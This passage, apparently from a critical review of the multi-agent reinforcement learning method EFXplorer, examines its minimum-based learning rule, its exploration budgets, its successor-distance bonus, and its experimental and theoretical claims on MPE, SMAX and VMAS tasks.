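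The agent then learns from the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose an action has a task advantage of −0.2 and a surplus of 0.5. Adding them with β = 1 gives +0.3, which encourages the action, while taking the minimum gives −0.2, which discourages it. Raising the surplus to 50 would raise the sum to 49.8 but leave the minimum at −0.2.

The rule that Son and colleagues implemented is different. It uses the minimum only to choose between two learning signals. If the task advantage is the smaller number, the agent learns from it. Otherwise, the agent learns from the bonus advantage, which is how much more exploration the action leads to than the agent's average. The bonus advantage can be positive when the surplus is negative:

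| Task advantage | Surplus | Bonus advantage | Sum, β = 1 | Minimum | Implemented rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 |

In the last row, the agent is well short of its budget and the action explores more than usual. The implemented rule encourages this harmful action more strongly than the weighted sum does. Subtracting an average is a standard way to reduce noise, and the paper's theorem about the learning signal allows it if the amount subtracted is the same for every action. The implemented rule doesn't meet this condition, because the amount it subtracts depends on which signal it selects, and therefore on the action.

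It is unclear how often this happens. Son and colleagues report that the task signal supplied at least 30% of the training samples at every checkpoint. They don't report how many of the remaining samples had a negative task advantage.

The task advantage is also a single number for the whole team. If B drops the beam while A is harmlessly inspecting a new corner, A's signal for that step can turn negative too. EFXplorer rewards each agent for its own exploration but doesn't identify which agent caused a loss.

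Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar team-level check in *MAGIC* and acknowledge that it does not assign individual credit. Their bonus measures how much an agent's action changes its teammates' future states, which they estimate with a learned model that simulates the action and its alternatives for several steps. They multiply the bonus by a gate between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's task advantage, then add the result to the task reward. The gate weakens a harmful bonus but may not remove it. For example, a logistic gate would still let through 45% of the bonus at a task advantage of −0.2. MAGIC improved final performance over leading earlier methods by an average of 26.9% in small particle-world tasks and 10.1% in StarCraft.

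### Raising the budget after good episodes

EFXplorer adjusts the budgets after each round of training, using that round's episodes.

1. It calculates each episode's task return and each agent's total bonus.
2. It keeps only the episodes whose task return is above a running reference.
3. Among these, it picks the one in which the team collected the largest total bonus.
4. It moves each agent's budget a fraction $\alpha_z$ of the way toward the bonus that the agent earned in that episode, and it moves the reference toward the episode's task return.

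Suppose a single agent has a budget of 2, the reference is 9, and $\alpha_z$ is 0.3. Four episodes have task returns of 7, 10, 12 and 15, with bonuses of 8, 3, 5 and 4. The first episode has the highest bonus but fails the task test. The highest bonus among the other three is 5, so the budget rises to 2.9. With the default update rate of 0.5, the reference rises to 10.5.

Picking the best episode also favors lucky ones. The MPE experiments ran 200 environments in parallel. If 100 episodes qualify and their bonuses are normally distributed and differ only by chance, the highest is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Gradual updates to the budget smooth out the fluctuations but don't remove this bias, so the budget drifts above what the agents normally achieve. Most surpluses are then negative, and the implemented rule tends to ignore the task when the surplus is negative.

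The running reference can never fall, because it changes only when an episode beats it and then moves toward that episode's return. In a rough calculation with normally distributed returns, a policy that isn't improving, and exploration unrelated to the task return, a reference that starts at the average return rises so high after ten updates that fewer than 1% of episodes beat it. The budgets would then nearly stop changing. Son and colleagues rejected a stricter reference, the best return so far, because noisy returns held the budgets back, but their running reference has a milder form of the same problem.

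Agents can improve faster than the reference changes, which may be why the problem did little visible harm. On two of three tasks, performance hardly depended on the update rate. In the package-pushing task, normalized return fell from 1.00 at a rate of 0.2 to 0.85 at 0.9. This drop could be due to chance, since there were only three runs per setting, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.19.

### A bonus based on travel

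Like the method of Oh and colleagues, EFXplorer bases its bonus on successor distance. Under the current policy, the distance from state $x$ to state $y$ is

$$d(x,y) = \ln\frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the discounted share of future time that an agent starting at $x$ spends at $y$. If the agent always gets from $x$ to $y$ in $k$ steps, $p(y \mid x)$ is $\gamma^k$ times $p(y \mid y)$, so the distance is $-k\ln\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 0.01 per step. If the agent gets there only one time in ten, the distance grows by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, the same increase as about 229 extra steps. Two points on opposite sides of a wall can therefore be close in space but far apart in successor distance.

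The bonus is the smallest distance to the current state from any state the agent visited earlier in the episode. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) introduced this formula for a single agent. Returning to an earlier state gives no bonus. Because the earlier states include the previous one, the bonus can't exceed the distance covered by the latest step. An ordinary step to a new state therefore gets a very small bonus, and a large bonus requires a step that the current policy rarely takes. Once the agent routinely crosses a difficult doorway, the bonus for crossing it shrinks.

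Each agent has its own distance network and uses only its own state, such as its position. Son and colleagues also tried the joint state of the whole team and the agents' observations, and both did worse on the tasks tested. Distances between joint states are hard to estimate, which is consistent with the theory of joint coverage. Observations include teammates' movements, so the distances keep changing as the teammates learn. Replacing successor distance with pseudo-counts, entropy or RND also lowered performance on these tasks.

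### Corridors, packages and battles

The main experiments cover three sets of tasks, with five runs per method. Agents trained for 30 million steps in MPE, a simple world of moving particles, and in SMAX, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles. They trained for 9 million steps in VMAS. Son and colleagues built EFXplorer on MAPPO and on IPPO, which trains each agent independently. They compared it with plain MAPPO and IPPO, COIN, which gives bonuses for curiosity and influence, HASAC, which rewards varied actions, and DiCO, which holds the difference between agents at a set level.

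In the hardest MPE task, two groups of four agents must swap sides through a corridor that fits at most two agents. The reward for approaching a goal is misleading near the entrance, because agents that head straight for their goals collide and block one another. In one recorded episode, an agent trained with EFXplorer took a detour to avoid a collision. Its task reward briefly fell while its bonus rose sharply. EFXplorer improved returns with both base algorithms across the benchmarks, but the paper shows its main results only as curves.

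In one SMAX task, five marines fight six. Returns are normalized so that a random policy scores 0 and a fixed reference performance scores 1. After 20 million steps, EFXplorer scored 0.80 and won 60% of battles, while weighted sums with β = 0.1 and β = 1 scored 0.31 and 0.30. EFXplorer's marines stayed together and drew out a few enemies at a time. When they attacked, they matched or outnumbered the enemies within range 80% of the time, compared with 30% and 22% for the weighted sums.

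Another experiment compared growing budgets with budgets frozen at their initial values. In the package-pushing task, the normalized return after 6 million steps was 0.76 with growing budgets and 0.16 with frozen ones. By 9 million steps, the returns were 1.07 and 0.80. In a task where four agents spin a rod at a target speed, the final scores were 1.01 and 0.96. Fixing the budget at a very high value also worked badly, because the agents explored too much to coordinate.

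EFXplorer took about 1.7 times as long to train as MAPPO and used twice the graphics memory, but the trained agents need no more resources to run.

### Are the alternatives really fragile?

Son and colleagues argue that a weighted sum depends on finding the right β. In the corridor, a weight of 0.1 led to effective exploration, while 0.02 and 1 both did worse. The package-pushing task was similarly sensitive. But in two other tasks, they averaged the final return over five settings of each method, with weights from 0.01 to 1:

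| Task | Weighted sum | Lagrangian | EFXplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six predators chasing two prey | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Spinning the rod | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Changing β a hundredfold hardly affected the average in either task. EFXplorer did learn slightly faster, reaching a return of 0.8 after 11.25 million steps instead of 11.70 million in the chase task, and after 2.25 million instead of 2.61 million in the rod task.

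Earlier in 2026, Oh and colleagues viewed the weighted sum more favorably in a paper that shares two authors with EFXplorer. They kept the sum but adjusted its weight during training. Among the methods they compared, a fixed weight of 0.1 on the same kind of bonus was statistically tied for best in the corridor and in both SMAX battles. However, its corridor results varied widely between runs, with an average of −259 and a standard deviation of 708. Neither paper tests EFXplorer against the adaptive weight, which would be the most useful comparison for a designer.

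The Lagrangian version learns from the bonus advantage plus λ times the task advantage, and it adjusts λ using the average task advantage over a batch. Son and colleagues object that an average can't block exploration at a particular step. If one action in a batch of 100 has a task advantage of −1 and the rest have +0.02, the average is slightly positive and λ falls despite the one clearly harmful action.

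The comparison has another weakness, which the paper does not mention. An advantage measures how an action compares with the policy's own average, so it should average about zero over the policy's own data. The adjustments to λ should therefore be small, and the step size of 0.001 makes them smaller still. If each round uses one full episode from each of the 200 MPE environments, training lasts about 590 rounds. Even an average advantage of 0.1 in every round would move λ by less than 0.06. So λ stays close to its starting value of 0.2 or 1, which would explain why that value mattered so much.

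The experiment thus mostly shows that a nearly fixed λ is hard to choose. EIPO adjusts its multiplier by comparing two policies, whose returns can differ substantially, but Son and colleagues did not test it in a team. In Oh and colleagues' tests, the Lagrangian method did badly in the SMAX battles but was best or tied for best on three robot-locomotion tasks.

### What the guarantee requires

Son and colleagues prove that the team's task return can't fall if, in every state, every joint action the new policy might take has a task advantage of at least zero. This condition is strict because policy networks for discrete actions normally give every available action some probability, however small. The reference policy's advantages average to zero in each state, so if none of them is negative, they must all be zero. For such networks, the guarantee therefore applies only where the choice of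 action doesn't affect the task return.

In practice, EFXplorer uses advantages estimated at the steps the agents visited. The paper bounds one source of error, the use of data from the old policy rather than the new one. The bound is $4\epsilon\gamma N\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest possible advantage, $N$ the number of agents and $\alpha$ the largest change in any agent's action probabilities. With $\epsilon = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, eight agents and a change of 1%, the bound is about 32 times the largest possible advantage. Son and colleagues note that it leaves out errors in the advantage estimates and the other approximations in the practical rule. Their case that EFXplorer protects task performance therefore depends on the experiments.

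### Before the team has scored

An exploration bonus matters most when the task gives no reward, but EFXplorer may do nothing then. If every episode returns zero and the reference is zero, no episode beats the reference, so the budgets can't grow. The task advantage is also zero everywhere. With a budget near zero, an agent that can expect any bonus has a positive surplus, so the task advantage is the smaller number and the agent learns from a signal of zero. A higher starting budget would start exploration, but only until the agents' expected bonus reached that budget.

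The experiments don't show whether this happens, because their rewards are frequent. The corridor task rewards every bit of progress toward a goal, and the chase has a penalty that depends on the distance to the prey. The VMAS tasks reward progress or the rod's speed. According to *JaxMARL* (2023), which introduced SMAX, half of the total return in every battle is for reducing the enemies' health. The package-pushing task comes closest to a rare reward, since one agent can hardly move the package alone. Its return was still only 0.02 after 3 million steps, but even a slight accidental push would produce some reward and let a budget grow.

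*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) describes a harder test, in which SMAX battles reward only kills and wins, or only the final result. The budget rule may need only a small fix. The constrained problem requires a task return at least equal to the reference, but the budget update uses only episodes that exceed it. If ties counted as well, every episode would qualify while all returns were zero, and the budgets could grow until the team found its first reward.
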